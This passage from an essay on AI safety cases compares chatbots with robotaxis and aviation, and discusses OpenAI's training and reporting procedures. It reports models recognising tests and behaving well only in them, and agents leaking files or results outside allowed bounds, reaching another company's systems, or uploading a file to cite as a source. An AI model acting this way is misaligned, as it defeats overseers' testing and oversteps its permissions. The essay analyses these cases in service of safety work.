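In the GPT-4o episode, as in the robotaxi cases, a learned system changed in a way its makers hadn't intended, the tests didn't measure that change, and people outside the company saw the result. The differences between them mostly make matters harder for AI developers.

A chatbot has no bounded operational design domain. Waymo can keep its cars out of a flooded street, but OpenAI had 500 million weekly users, in every culture, who could ask ChatGPT about anything. The company admitted that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Because of this shift, a safety case for an assistant that helps with homework and code could have gone out of date without any change to the software.

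Many of the harms also involve no visible event. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after using a risk-classification system. Families lost homes and marriages, but each accusation could look like an ordinary administrative decision. Dobbe argues that whoever controls a system must be able to observe its state, and that the analysis must include the people the system affects. An AI developer can see the conversation but usually can't see what the user does afterwards.

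If one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm from following bad advice in a given week, that is 5,000 people among 500 million users. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about one of them, and that person might well have rated the answer positively.

Users also adapt to a model, and their feedback can change it. Pedestrians may learn how robotaxis behave, but they don't give feedback on how the cars should drive. OpenAI had used ratings from users in training, and admitted that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with the model change over time. Some users also deliberately look for ways around a model's rules and share what works. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations can then quickly become common, and the methods described earlier for inferring safety from past exposure would no longer apply.

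Finally, a model may notice that it is being tested. If it misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, its measured failure rate will be 0.5%. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work. Test recognition can also undermine repeated tests, so a dynamic safety case would need evidence from real use, collected in a way the model can't detect.

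### Safety cases for training runs

A model can also do damage before its release. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had missed, such as publishing results outside the company when it had been told to share them internally. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that watches the whole task before restoring limited access.

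This is close to the cycle that Denney and colleagues described for aircraft, but the evidence that the fix worked is modest. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had gone wrong, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. Like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, this test mainly covers failures that the engineers had already studied.

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

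*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure more fully. After a team writes the safety case, someone else looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. Once training starts, it pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

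The dissenting report can help with unlisted hazards, unlike a routine audit, because its author has to look for what is missing. But the author is a colleague and may miss the same hazards as the rest of the team. The veto would have helped in April 2025 only if a leader had taken the testers' unease seriously.

OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected training run when a new finding, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the safety case. That goes further than the UN regulation on automated driving, under which an approval doesn't lapse when the safety argument behind it fails. OpenAI's guidelines cover only training, though, and the company was still putting them into practice. Feakins and colleagues had warned against splitting safety cases by stage, because decisions in training affect what happens in use.

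OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company had also cut frontier training off from the live internet.

The clearest commitment to later revision covers a different set of documents, the safety reports on OpenAI's most capable models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has undertaken under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update these reports. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. This second requirement matters more, because six months is a long interval for a product like GPT-4o, which had five major updates in its first year. OpenAI's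 *Frontier Governance Framework* also limits these assessments to catastrophic and systemic risks, so a model's excessive flattery might not count, even if it misled many people.

### Harms too severe to learn from

Revising a safety case after a failure makes sense only if people can survive the failure and correct it. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, says that aviation learnt through accidents but that AI developers shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. An air crash kills at most a few hundred people, and investigators can study the wreckage. A pandemic started with a model's help could kill far more people before anyone revised the safety case. Cârlan and colleagues accept that for the most severe risks, the first version of the argument has to be right.

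One reply is to act on what a model can do before someone misuses it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay work if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, ordinary users must have no easy way to get that help from it. The capability comes before the harm, so it can serve as a leading indicator. A developer still has to think of the capability and test for it successfully, which is harder if the model recognises the test.

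Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before somebody notices it. It works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. Suppose 1,000 employees each give a model 50 tasks a day for a month without a disaster. By the rule of three, after those 1.5 million tasks we can be 95% confident that the rate of disaster is below one in 500,000. If the public then sets 100 million tasks a day, a rate below that limit could still mean up to 200 disasters a day. A developer that lets anyone download the model loses even this protection, because it can't recall the copies.

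Developers can also learn from near misses if they hear about them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for disclosing cases in which models act against their instructions or intended goals, along with six initial reports. Any employee can flag a case, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The company aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but sets no deadline for complex cases, which may be the ones other developers most urgently need to know about.

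The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a model that couldn't find a source during a test in October 2025, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. In April 2026, agents told to use only local files shared some through the public internet. The same behaviour could do serious damage with confidential data. The first case took eleven months to become public, and OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how often such incidents happen. Outsiders would need the total number of incidents and tasks to estimate a surprise rate.

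Near misses help least with disasters that have no smaller version. A model that shares files too freely will probably do so many times before it leaks something vital. But if a model gives one capable person the missing step towards a biological weapon, the developer's records may contain only a conversation that looks like a student asking about chemistry.
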